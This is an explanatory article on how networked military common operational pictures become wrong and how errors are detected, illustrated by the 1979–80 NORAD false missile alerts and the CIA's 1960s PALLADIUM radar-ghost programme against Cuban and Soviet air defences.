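# Detecting corrupted data in networked common operational pictures

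## What a common operational picture is and how it becomes wrong

A common operational picture (COP) is a shared display of where forces are and who they are. Armed forces build it from many sources and view it in many places, such as a ship's operations room, an air operations centre or a national headquarters. It usually looks like a digital map, with symbols for friendly, hostile, neutral and unknown aircraft, ships and ground units. Commanders use it to decide where to send forces and, in combat, what to shoot at.

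*Operating Policy* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2024) repeats the US definition of a common operational picture as "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one Command". In practice the screens differ. Fox (2021), in *Building Situational Awareness in Joint and Combined Operations*, first published in 1999, explains that each staff filters the data for its own job and that only the underlying databases are common. An error in those databases can therefore reach every staff at once. How soon anyone notices depends largely on how the data got there, so it helps to follow a single aircraft from the first radar echo.

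### From radar echo to headquarters screen

An aircraft flies towards a warship at 480 knots. The ship's radar sends out pulses and some of the energy bounces back. The delay gives the range, and the direction of the beam gives the bearing. When the returning signal exceeds a set threshold, the radar registers a detection. As Bath (2002) points out in *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking*, detections are anonymous, meaning that, to a first approximation, a blip from one aircraft looks like a blip from any other.

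The ship's computer therefore has to decide which blips belong together. It groups those that fit one path and works out a position and velocity. The result is a track, the running record of one object, with its position, motion, identity and number. Before each new detection the computer predicts where the aircraft should be, and it accepts a blip that falls close enough to the prediction. Then it corrects itself. In simplified form:

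new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The gain, K, sets the weight of the new measurement. If the prediction is 10.0 km, the measurement is 10.4 km and K is 0.5, the new estimate is 10.2 km. Each step depends on the one before, so a single wrongly grouped blip can pull the track off course and make the next wrong grouping more likely.

Several ships and aircraft can detect the same target. Track correlation means deciding whether reports from different sensors describe the same object, and sensor fusion means combining those reports into one estimate. Software does most of this, but a human track manager steps in when two symbols appear for what looks like one aircraft.

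The next step is to identify the track. IFF (identification friend or foe) sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. A correct answer identifies the aircraft as friendly, but a missing answer reveals very little, since the equipment may be off or broken. Operators also consider speed, route and intelligence before giving the track a label such as friend, neutral, unknown, suspect or hostile.

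The ship then shares the track over Link 16, the radio data network that US and allied ships, aircraft and ground units use to exchange tracks and their own positions. According to Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014), a manufacturer's guide, the network divides each second into 128 time slots and allocates them among its members. It hops between frequencies to resist jamming and encrypts messages. Encryption protects a message in transit but does not check its accuracy, so if a properly equipped ship has its own position wrong, it will still broadcast that position to the network.

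Sharing also adds delay. Bath describes a radar that measures every 2 seconds and a network that passes on an update only every 12 seconds. A distant user may then have to project an aircraft's track forward by 14 seconds, during which the aircraft covers about 3.5 km. The area where it could be is three to five times as wide as after 2 seconds.

The track then passes from the network up the chain of command. According to *Common Tactical Picture Reporting Requirements* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2012), each component of a task force keeps its own tactical picture. The task force merges these into a common tactical picture, which feeds the COP for the whole theatre. The theatre COPs feed a global one. The data therefore passes through several computers between the original echo and the symbol an officer sees in a distant headquarters.

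To trace it back, that officer needs its provenance, the record of which sensor or person the data came from, when, and how it changed along the way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require anyone connecting an outside system to the US COP to declare planned format changes and onward sharing, and to describe how and when the system will process the data, so that differences from the original can be understood. These declarations are useful for documenting the connections between systems, but they don't record the history of an individual track.

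### Who manages the tracks

Responsibility for the picture follows the chain of command. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Global Command and Control System Common Operational Picture Reporting Requirements* (2008, replaced by a 2020 edition), the air commander's track manager normally handles airborne contacts up to 100,000 feet. The maritime, land and special operations commanders have their own track managers. A fusion centre assembles the theatre picture, and US Strategic Command manages the global one.

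Only the authority that reports a track may delete it or merge it with another. The theatre's track manager and certain designated sites can override this, but only when "sufficient information proves that erroneous tracks exist". The rule is meant to stop a careless operator from removing a real enemy from everybody's map. It also means that a watch officer who suspects another unit's track has to persuade its owner, or someone senior, before the symbol is removed.

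The 2008 rules also set desired limits on how old a track may be. The limit is 3 minutes for aircraft, 15 minutes for friendly ships, and 24 hours for hostile ships. A ship making 20 knots covers 480 nautical miles in a day, so a hostile ship's symbol can meet the standard and still be hundreds of miles out. The long limit presumably reflects a judgement that an old fix on an enemy is better than none, and the Joint Chiefs urge "extreme caution" in deleting tracks.

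### Five ways the picture goes wrong

A unit can report a false position for itself. For example, a patrol boat's satellite receiver puts it eight miles east of where it is, and the boat broadcasts that position. The picture at headquarters now shows the boat inside a neighbour's waters. The boat's radar measures other ships' positions relative to the boat, so every contact it reports is also shifted eight miles east.

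*A false track*, which matches no real object. On a humid evening a coastal radar picks up turbulent air, the computer builds a track from the echoes, and the watch reports a drone approaching the harbour at 60 knots. The physics is real enough. Masinsin (2000), in *The Single Integrated Air Picture*, a Marine Corps War College paper, describes clutter of this kind that appears to move at about that speed and returns an echo like a small air target's. Masinsin also explains how one real aircraft acquires two symbols, when two radars disagree slightly about where north is. An error of 5 thousandths of a radian shifts an aircraft 300 km away by 1.5 km, which may be enough for the software to treat it as two. (Masinsin writes of tens of kilometres, which is more than the geometry allows for so small an angle.)

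A track can carry the wrong identity. When a friendly fighter and a hostile one cross at close range, the computer can assign each one's detections to the other's track, which labels the friendly fighter "hostile". Bath calls this a track swap and warns that a missile may go after the friendly fighter while nobody engages the hostile one. Engineers can make swaps rarer by tightening the rule for grouping detections, but then single aircraft split into two tracks more often, and operators who know that only one aircraft is there start to lose faith in the display.

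A *stale record* was once true but is now out of date. For example, a missile battery leaves an orchard at midnight, and the planning map still shows it there the next morning. A worse error can occur when a battery moves only a short way and switches on its radar, because the software may match the new signal to the old site. The record then looks current but gives the wrong coordinates.

A common operational picture can omit an object that is present. If a helicopter flies behind a ridge and no radar detects it, the map shows empty sky. Storage limits can also cause omissions. The Marine Corps air operations system that Masinsin describes could store 250 tracks and discarded any beyond that without displaying them. Air traffic off Virginia exceeded the limit at busy times during exercises.

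Each of these errors can come from a fault, from a human mistake or from an enemy.

| Error | Fault | Human error | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| False position for one's own unit | Navigation equipment drifts | Operator types the wrong coordinates | Enemy spoofs the satellite signal, sending a false one that the receiver accepts |
| False track | Radar tracks clutter | Operator enters a sighting in the wrong place | Enemy transmits false echoes |
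| Wrong identity | Computer swaps two tracks | Operator mislabels an airliner | Enemy aircraft imitates a friendly code |
| Stale record | Data link freezes | Nobody updates the database | Enemy moves out and leaves a decoy |
| Missing object | Terrain or an overloaded computer | Operator filters out the wrong tracks | Enemy keeps its radars off, or jams, drowning signals in noise |

The three causes can look the same on the screen. Robertson, in *Integrity of a Common Operating Picture in Military Situational Awareness*, describes a broken link to a system that supplies aircraft positions. Some displays keep the last known positions, which the commander may mistake for live data. Others clear them, and the commander cannot tell whether the link is down or there are no aircraft. Even a commander who knows the link is down does not know whether it failed or was sabotaged, or whether to trust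 the data when it comes back. Robertson adds, from experience rather than experiment, that commanders tend either to trust the whole picture or to reject all of it, including the good data.

The cause still affects how hard corrupted data is to detect. A fault produces absurd data, which is easy to catch, as readily as plausible data, but an enemy can make detection harder by choosing data that the operator already expects.

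### Why agreement between screens proves little

*Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003), a US joint technical report by the SIAP System Engineering Task Force, defines measures for these errors in the air picture. Suppose ten aircraft are flying, and a ship has eleven tracks on nine of them and one more track that matches no real object. Completeness is 9 out of 10, or 90 per cent. Ambiguity is 11 tracks for 9 aircraft, or about 1.2. One track in twelve, about 8 per cent, is spurious.

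The task force measured "commonality" separately. A picture is common when every participant holds the same track number, position and identity for an object, even if that information is wrong. If every ship identifies the same airliner as a hostile bomber, the picture is still common on that point.

Correctness is much harder to measure, because someone has to know what was really in the sky. The task force conceded that in live exercises with uncontrolled commercial traffic, testers cannot always tell a spurious track from a real aircraft. For those cases, it suggested estimating quality by comparing one participant's data with another's. Although agreement between participants is often weak evidence that their data is correct, the comparison does catch some errors. Masinsin gives an example in which one unit held track 1057 as hostile while a radar aircraft held it as unknown, so at least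 one of them needed to recheck it.

On a Link 16 network, the unit with the best data on a track normally reports it, and the other units display that report. Suppose a destroyer reports a false track. A duty officer ashore doubts it and calls the carrier, which confirms that it holds the contact too. The officer feels reassured but has no new evidence, because both are looking at the destroyer's report. The officer would learn more by asking whether the carrier's own radar has detected anything at that spot, and whether it could have done so at that range.

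The officer needs an independent check, meaning evidence that the same fault or deception would not also corrupt. The number of instruments is a poor guide to independence. Two satellite receivers on one mast will both accept the same false signal, whereas a bearing on a lighthouse does not depend on satellites. A second report also adds little if it is the first one arriving by a longer route. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told each regional command to share only data originating in its own area, partly to prevent such duplicates.

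Fillman (2021), a US Air Force major, argues in *Suppression of Enemy Air Defenses (SEAD) Battle Tracking Challenges in Contested Environments* that an air COP "creates the potential illusion of truth data" and inevitably leads its users into confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The article argues from professional experience and does not demonstrate that this bias is inevitable. The Air Land Sea Application Center, a multi-service body, published it with a disclaimer that the opinions are the contributor's own.

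The mechanism is still plausible, because a symbol at an exact point on the map looks the same whether the evidence behind it is ten seconds or ten hours old. Fillman proposes attaching a probability to each enemy radar, such as 0.7 that it is still working and is where the map shows it, and updating that probability as evidence comes in.

### Time to notice and time to correct

Two intervals describe how long a false picture does harm. The time to notice runs from the first false data until someone recognises that the picture is wrong. The time to correct runs from the same point until the people acting on the false data stop doing so. Four things must happen before they stop: a discrepancy becomes visible, someone sees it, that person judges the data false, and the warning reaches those acting on the data.

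In a hypothetical case, a frigate's satellite position becomes false at 02:00. At 02:40 the ship's radar begins to show a headland where the chart shows open water. The navigator compares the two at 03:05, suspects the radar first, and decides at 03:20 that the satellite position is wrong. At 03:50 the warning reaches a patrol aircraft that has been searching around the false position, and the crew breaks off the search. Measured from 02:00, the time to notice is 80 minutes and the time to correct is 110. The navigator spends only 15 of those minutes weighing the evidence. For the first 40 minutes there is no sign of the error, and that stage might last days if the frigate were in mid-ocean with no other way to fix its position.

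The first stage depends on whether an independent check exists. For the second, someone has to be looking, although a statistical test on the track or an AI-assisted fusion system may flag the problem. Confirmation bias mostly affects the third, where a harmless explanation is nearly always available. The fourth depends on radios and on authority. Masinsin reports that the cruiser USS Horne had at best 80 per cent connectivity with other units on an older data link, and at worst under 15 per cent. A correction sent over such a link may reach only some screens.

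Official deadlines cover only the last part of this sequence. The 2024 Joint Chiefs of Staff rules require an important site to report an unscheduled outage of the COP system within 10 minutes of discovering it, but they set no limit on how long discovery may take. They cover lost equipment, lost connections, failed sensors and growing delays, so a working link that carries a false position would not obviously count as an outage.

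## False missile attacks on NORAD's displays, 1979 and 1980

Four times between November 1979 and June 1980, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) sent other command posts false warnings of Soviet missiles. NORAD is a joint US and Canadian command whose operations centre is inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Declassified memos and chronologies record the times of these events to the minute, and in places to the second, which is precise enough to measure how soon people noticed the errors and how long they took to stand down.

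### Two displays at each post

Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the network for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites watched for the infrared glow of rocket motors, and ground radars then tracked the missiles. NORAD analysed the data from all these sensors and sent the results to three other posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie, Maryland.

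The satellites and the PAVE PAWS coastal radars also reported directly to all four posts. A duty officer at SAC therefore had two displays of any attack by submarine-launched missiles, one computed from the sensors' own data and one from NORAD's summary. The northern radars that would track land-based missiles reported only to NORAD, so the officer's only direct evidence of a land-based attack came from the satellites.

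Infrared satellites and radar work well together because they fail for different reasons. Something hot on the ground can look like a rocket motor to a satellite, but it gives a radar nothing to track. Conversely, in October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary. An infrared satellite would have detected no launch, but the United States did not yet have a network of them.

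William Odom, a military aide at the White House, described a more recent case to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, one of three West Coast radars reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The Pentagon duty officer considered bringing Brzezinski and the defence secretary onto the call, but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. A second radar might have tracked the same debris, so it was a weaker check than a satellite would have been.

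When data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts held a telephone conference. The lowest level, a missile display conference, was routine. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 in 1979 for events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and another 78 for possible threats to North America. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers and started steps to protect forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

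Nearly all of this traffic began with something a sensor had really detected. NORAD told the senators that its own computers and communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year. It kept no record of those occasions before June 1980.

### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false and began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president.

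Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the event to President Carter in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). He wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds because they could compare NORAD's display with data directly from the sensors. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites showed no launches. Brown said the conference judged the warning false in under six minutes.

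The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. The two figures may cover different intervals, since Brown counted from the first alarm to the conference's evaluation and the foundation counted from the first test data to NORAD's own assessment. The foundation also says the test data ran for three minutes, which would mean it had stopped before anyone formally judged it false.

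The accounts also differ on how far the alert went. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes bomber crews boarding their aircraft and missile crews on the highest alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any US nuclear force. Brown had better access to the facts, but he also had a reason to reassure Carter. According to notes in the State Department's *National Security Policy*, Carter wrote on the memo that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately". The deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, complained that it was "not possible to figure out what happened".

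According to declassified records, NORAD was testing its new warning computers, known as the 427M system, with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays. The U.S. Space Force describes a scheduled test on an off-line backup. The popular explanation is simply that someone loaded the wrong tape. Press reports said so at the time, based on Pentagon briefings, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* still refers to "the training tape".

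A recording probably played a part in the 1979 false alarm. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), which briefed NATO allies, refers to a "test tape". But a review board spent four months on the question without establishing that anyone had selected the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported to the Air Force chief of staff that the board could not reproduce the exact failure of the Message Generator Recorder, and he left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

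Testing on the live system was a known risk. NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart that they had asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money for it.

### 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980

The next false warning, on 28 May 1980, lasted six seconds. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, and at nearly the same moment Fort Ritchie's showed 9,000. Brown described this to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Staff recognised the figures as an anomaly and alerted nobody, though NORAD began a technical investigation.

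The fault came back six days later, in the early hours of 3 June. Most of the times below come from *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura 1980), a NORAD chronology, and the rest come from Brown's memo. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in nuclear forces, combined them in 2023 on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces and gave them in US Eastern time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
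| 02:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports "all clear", with no detection by any sensor |
| 02:29 | SAC apparently orders engines off, with crews staying aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display begins to show 200 missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
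| 02:40 | NORAD judges the data false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:57 | The conference ends |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Shortly after 02:39, the Pentagon's display changed to show 220 land-based missiles, all marked as already landed. The president's command aircraft, at Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington, taxied into position for take-off. By then the missiles had disappeared from the display, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated. The aircraft's Pacific counterpart took off and stayed in the air for several hours.

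The accounts differ in timing and detail. Hart and Goldwater put the start of the incident at about 02:26. Only they report that SAC telephoned NORAD as soon as the count rose and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch. Brown's memo omits the order to shut down engines and places NORAD's assessment after the threat assessment conference began, whereas Budura says NORAD judged the data false nine minutes before the conference.

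The date of the best-known story from these months is also uncertain. In it, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection quotes the story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House aide, and dates the call to 9 November 1979. The hour and the numbers fit 3 June 1980 better, and Odom listened in on that night's conference call, which he found "eerie", according to documents the National Security Archive published later.

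After the false alarm on 3 June, NORAD added a software trap to catch the error if it recurred, then returned its computers to the configuration they had been in that day to try to reproduce it. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, but the trap missed it. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020. Two minutes later, SAC again sent its crews to start engines. NORAD reported no attack three and a half minutes after the first false count, and the conference closed half a minute later. False counts kept appearing for another ten minutes, and SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first one.

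*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists a threat assessment conference on 6 June. This is probably a mistake, because a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), put the response below that level.

### How a chip produced missiles, and what gave it away

NORAD checked its lines to the other posts by continuously sending them a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A device called a multiplexer prepared these messages after the main computer had finished its analysis. When a 46-cent chip in the multiplexer failed, 2s began to replace some of the zeros at random, so that 000 became 002 or 200. The errors differed from post to post. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and stayed correct, and NORAD had no display of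 what it was sending to the other posts.

This explanation leaves some questions unanswered. Podvig points out that replacing zeros with 2s cannot produce the 6 missiles of 6 June or the 9,000 of 28 May. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Hart and Goldwater, however, treated the 6 June alarm itself as a successful reproduction of the failure. Ford Aerospace engineers examined the part and concluded that it was the cause.

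Air Force staff told the senators that all the posts had concluded within minutes that the data was false. The most important of their three reasons was that the sensors had detected nothing. The direct lines helped mainly because they bypassed the multiplexer. The fault was downstream of the sensors, so any line that did this would have exposed it, whatever type of sensor it came from. Having both satellites and radars still made the empty displays more convincing, because both would have had to miss hundreds of missiles.

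The missile counts also did not fit the pattern of a real attack, in which the satellites should report first, the coastal radars within minutes and the northern radars several minutes after that. On 3 June the count rose from 2 to 200 in seconds and vanished, and then the displays showed a different kind of missile.

Finally, the command posts' displays differed. At 02:31 SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles and the Pentagon's showed none, although both should have been receiving the same message from NORAD, so at least one screen had to be wrong. The mismatch appeared only because the chip corrupted each post's message separately. In November 1979 SAC and the Pentagon had both received the same simulated attack, which was designed to look real, so officers had to rely much more on the sensors.

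### Why the alerts outlasted the doubt

On 3 June NORAD reported all clear three minutes after the first false count. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, likewise told Carter that the right people had recognised the error "within 2-3 minutes". SAC's crews stayed in their aircraft until 02:58. On these figures the time to notice was 3 minutes and the time to correct was 33 minutes, or several hours if one counts the Pacific command aircraft. On 6 June the times were about 3.5 and 17 minutes.

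Part of the gap was deliberate. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews on any indication of attack, even a doubtful one, because bombers on the ground would have only minutes to escape. An unnecessary engine start does little harm, and the commander can reverse it. Hart and Goldwater called the step prudent, which seems fair for 02:27. Prudence is a poor explanation for the following half hour, and a worse one for 6 June, when SAC waited 13 minutes after the conference had closed, although everyone knew about the fault.

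The conference procedure added to the delay. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference "as a way of terminating the incident" and making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically set off measures to protect command aircraft, so a plane took off eleven minutes after NORAD had judged the data false.

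Podvig finds the senators' explanation too generous and sees no good reason for the conference. Podvig suspects that the checklists had no entry for a display that nobody trusted, and expects the problem to be harder if an AI assessment replaces the numbers. It may also have mattered that NORAD could not see its own outgoing messages. Its officers could say that the sensors were clear, but not why SAC's displays showed 2,020 missiles.

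### Brown's "human safeguards" and the critics

Brown advised Carter to say publicly that computers would sometimes produce misleading warnings, but that the human safeguards would catch all false alerts "no matter how they are generated" and there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action. A week earlier, Brown had privately called the situation "very serious" and worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

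The events partly support what he said. Officers identified all four false warnings, and none of the responses went beyond precautions. But four successes cannot justify a promise about every possible fault, especially since all four faults were inside NORAD's computers and did not affect the sensors. A false signal from a satellite would have reached both displays at SAC. The duty officer would then have had to wait for radar, and there might be little time to wait if the missile came from a submarine.

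The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same errors could have had worse consequences at another moment, such as during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. On 15 March 1980, only eleven weeks before the June alarms, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of training. The early path of one could have led to the United States, and the posts held a threat assessment conference. If the chip had failed that morning, officers would have seen real launches on one display and hundreds of false ones on the other, and they could not have dismissed the alarm on the grounds that the sensors showed no launches.

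Sagan also objects that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual for organisational failures. The record mostly supports this objection. People chose to test lines with blank attack warnings, and to develop software on the live system after the request for a separate one had failed. GAO traced the June alarms to both the faulty chip and insufficient software checks on outgoing messages.

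In the late 1970s the United States added an option to launch its missiles in response to a warning, while an attack was still on its way. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of nuclear command arrangements, argued that this weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation. Odom had raised a similar objection inside the White House in 1979. In a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), he wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" for such a decision. The timings from June give the objection some support. A land-based missile needs about 30 minutes to arrive, and SAC took 33 minutes to stand down from an attack that NORAD had discounted after three minutes.

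Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the posts had decided that the data was false, and worried that the same officers might not have recognised a real attack that began during the confusion. The incidents of 1979 and 1980 do not show whether they could have.

### What NORAD and SAC changed

As a first step after 3 June, the command posts kept a secure telephone line permanently open so they could tell each other at once if a display was wrong. After 6 June, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software.

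Over the following months, NORAD redesigned the line check so that the message no longer looked like an attack warning. New programs compared each outgoing message with the data used to create it. NORAD's staff also got a display of what they were sending, with an alarm that sounded if a real warning went out. GAO reported that NORAD's commander now released all outgoing warnings. A separate test facility, which might have prevented the November 1979 alarm, opened at a cost of $16 million.

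The change most relevant to the false alerts was at SAC, where, under most conditions, duty officers now had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's summary before sending crews to their aircraft. They had been able to make that comparison all along. Some of the new instructions to commanders are still secret. The government declassified the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) in January 2025 but withheld the passage on what the commands were to do.

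False warnings continued, though Blair wrote in the early 1990s that the later ones had not triggered alerts. Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that NORAD was still working on the problem. NORAD's computers and those at the other three posts also processed data differently, so they could produce different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognised this in 1980 but had resolved only about half of the differences by 1985. Two posts could therefore disagree when nothing had failed, which made disagreement a less reliable sign of a fault than it had been in June 1980.

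## Radar ghosts fed to Cuban and Soviet air defences in the 1960s

In the early 1960s the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran a programme called PALLADIUM, which transmitted imitation echoes to Soviet radars, whose operators then saw aircraft that did not exist. Because the raw radar signal was itself false, checking it would not have helped those operators. At NORAD, by contrast, the fault was in the computers that processed the sensor data, so officers who looked at the direct sensor data could see that no missiles were coming.

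The main account comes from S. Eugene Poteat, the engineer who ran the programme. His *Engineering in the CIA* (1999) reworks an article he wrote for *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's own journal. The CIA was building a spy plane, the Oxcart, to fly at about 90,000 feet and more than three times the speed of sound. Its designers shaped it to return a very small radar echo, but nobody knew how small the echo had to be to escape detection. Poteat explains that the programme was meant to measure this. The answer mattered because President Eisenhower, Poteat recalls in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence* (2014), would not allow flights over the Soviet Union unless the CIA could prove the aircraft invisible to radar.

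The answer depended on the power of the Soviet radars, the sensitivity of their receivers and the skill of their operators. The CIA measured power from a distance, using instruments aboard a cargo plane in the Berlin air corridors and a reconnaissance aircraft flying around the Soviet periphery. *Quality Elint* (Goldberg, 1968), another article from the agency's journal, dates an expansion of these measurements to 1962–63. Sensitivity and skill were harder to measure, since very little about a receiver can be detected from a distance. The engineers decided to send the radars targets of known size and find out which ones the crews noticed.

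### How a delayed pulse makes an aircraft

Because a radar judges range by delay, a late echo looks like a distant one. The PALLADIUM equipment picked up the radar's pulse, held it in a variable delay line (a circuit that stores a signal for an adjustable time) and sent it back. The radar received a pulse of the kind it expected, only later than a reflection from the transmitter's own position would have arrived. It therefore showed an object farther away:

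apparent range = range of transmitter + (speed of light × added delay) / 2

Each extra microsecond of delay moves the ghost 150 metres outwards. If the engineer shortens the delay by about 1.65 microseconds every second, the ghost appears to fly towards the radar at 480 knots.

A ghost's signal must also have the right strength. A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the strength of the returning signal falls with the fourth power of the distance. An aircraft at half the range returns a signal 16 times as strong, and a ghost that approaches without strengthening in this way may look odd to an experienced operator. Because the CIA had already measured the radars' power and coverage, its engineers could calculate the echo that an aircraft of any size would return from any point, which let them imitate a large bomber or something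 barely visible.

Air & Space Forces Magazine contrasts this kind of deception with jamming. Jamming hides the real aircraft behind static, but operators who see the static know that somebody is interfering. A well-made false echo gives them no such warning.

### Listening to the radar crews

PALLADIUM was unusual because the Americans could listen to the radar crews' reactions to the ghost, whereas a deceiver normally cannot see the victim's screen. Each operation had a CIA team to generate the ghost, a military support team, and a team from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Poteat's group had found that certain Soviet communication links revealed in real time whether the radar crews had detected and were tracking the ghost.

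The Americans had used the same method with a real aircraft. Over the Sea of Japan, an RB-47 reconnaissance plane abruptly dropped 5,000 feet and climbed back. A nearby NSA station confirmed that the Soviets had observed and reported the change, so analysts knew that the new Soviet early-warning radar, known in the West as Tall King, could measure height.

The engineers could also vary the ghost's apparent size. The smallest ghost that a crew reported showed the combined detection limit of the receiver and its operators. The test could not distinguish a weak receiver from an inattentive operator, but the Oxcart's planners only needed the combined limit.

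Listening also let the CIA manage suspicion. If the defenders launched fighters, the engineers would hear about it and could move the ghost or switch it off. Without that feedback, a deceiver has to guess how long to continue. But intercepts reveal only what operators report, so a crew that doubted a blip and passed it on anyway would have sounded much like one that believed it.

### The ghost fighter off Havana

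Poteat describes one operation in detail. A US destroyer from Key West, Florida, lay off the Cuban coast, hidden from the Soviet radars near Havana but with its PALLADIUM antenna just above their horizon. The equipment generated a radar ghost that looked like a US fighter flying from Key West to cross Cuba. A submarine that had slipped into Havana Bay was to surface briefly and release balloons carrying metallic spheres of different sizes into the ghost's path.

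The CIA expected the early-warning radar to track the intruder first. The SA-2 anti-aircraft missile crews would then switch on their own radar to prepare to fire, and notice and report the spheres. The smallest sphere they reported would indicate the size of the smallest aircraft they could detect. Poteat writes that the team got the answers it wanted.

The defenders also sent up Cuban fighters. The engineers kept the ghost just ahead of them while NSA linguists listened aboard the destroyer. Then a Cuban pilot radioed that he had the intruder in sight and was about to make a firing pass. Poteat nodded to the engineer, who turned the system off.

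If the story is accurate, sending someone to look produced a confirmation of the ghost instead of exposing it. Poteat doesn't say how long the deception lasted, but Havana is about 90 nautical miles from Key West, which a fighter at 480 knots covers in about 11 minutes. Dodging the interceptors would have added to that, but the ghost probably lasted for minutes rather than hours. In none of Poteat's versions does anyone on the Cuban or Soviet side notice the deception before it ends, so its length is only a minimum for how long they would have taken to detect it.

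The delayed pulse affected only the radar, and Poteat does not explain how the pilot could see an aircraft that was not there. The pilot may have glimpsed another aircraft, or a reflection, and taken it for the one his controllers had told him to expect. He may also have seen one of the spheres, which were real objects that the submarine was supposed to release into the ghost's path.

The ghost's disappearance should have been a clue, since a real fighter does not usually vanish from radar just as a pursuer closes in. But a real fighter may dive below the radar's coverage or crash, and a controller had good reason to prefer one of those explanations if a pilot had reported a sighting.

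### How far to trust the accounts

The Palladium programme is well attested. The Associated Press (2001) named it in its coverage of newly declassified documents about the CIA's scientific work. The Havana story is less certain. Poteat published his versions more than thirty years after the event, he was proud of the project, and the story ends with a very neat punchline. His versions agree closely, but they can't corroborate each other because they all come from his memory.

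T. D. Barnes, a radar specialist who also worked on PALLADIUM, tells part of the story differently in TWZ's *Area 51 Veteran And CIA Electronic Warfare Pioneer Weigh In*. He recalls a C-97 carrying the equipment and a Russian MiG-15 pilot who claimed to see the target and to have "a lock on it". Barnes gives another version in extracts from Annie Jacobsen's book *Area 51*, reproduced in Isegoria's *The CIA learned what the Soviets could and could not see* (2024). In that version, a real American aircraft flies to the edge of Cuban airspace and turns back while the team records the signals of the radars and fighters that respond. The team also transmits a signal that makes the MiG pilots think a missile has locked on to them.

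These accounts seem more likely to be versions of a single story that changed as colleagues retold it. It would be a surprising coincidence if a Cuban pilot and a Russian pilot had each claimed to see a ghost. They could still be separate operations, because Poteat says the CIA ran PALLADIUM around the world from ground bases, ships and submarines.

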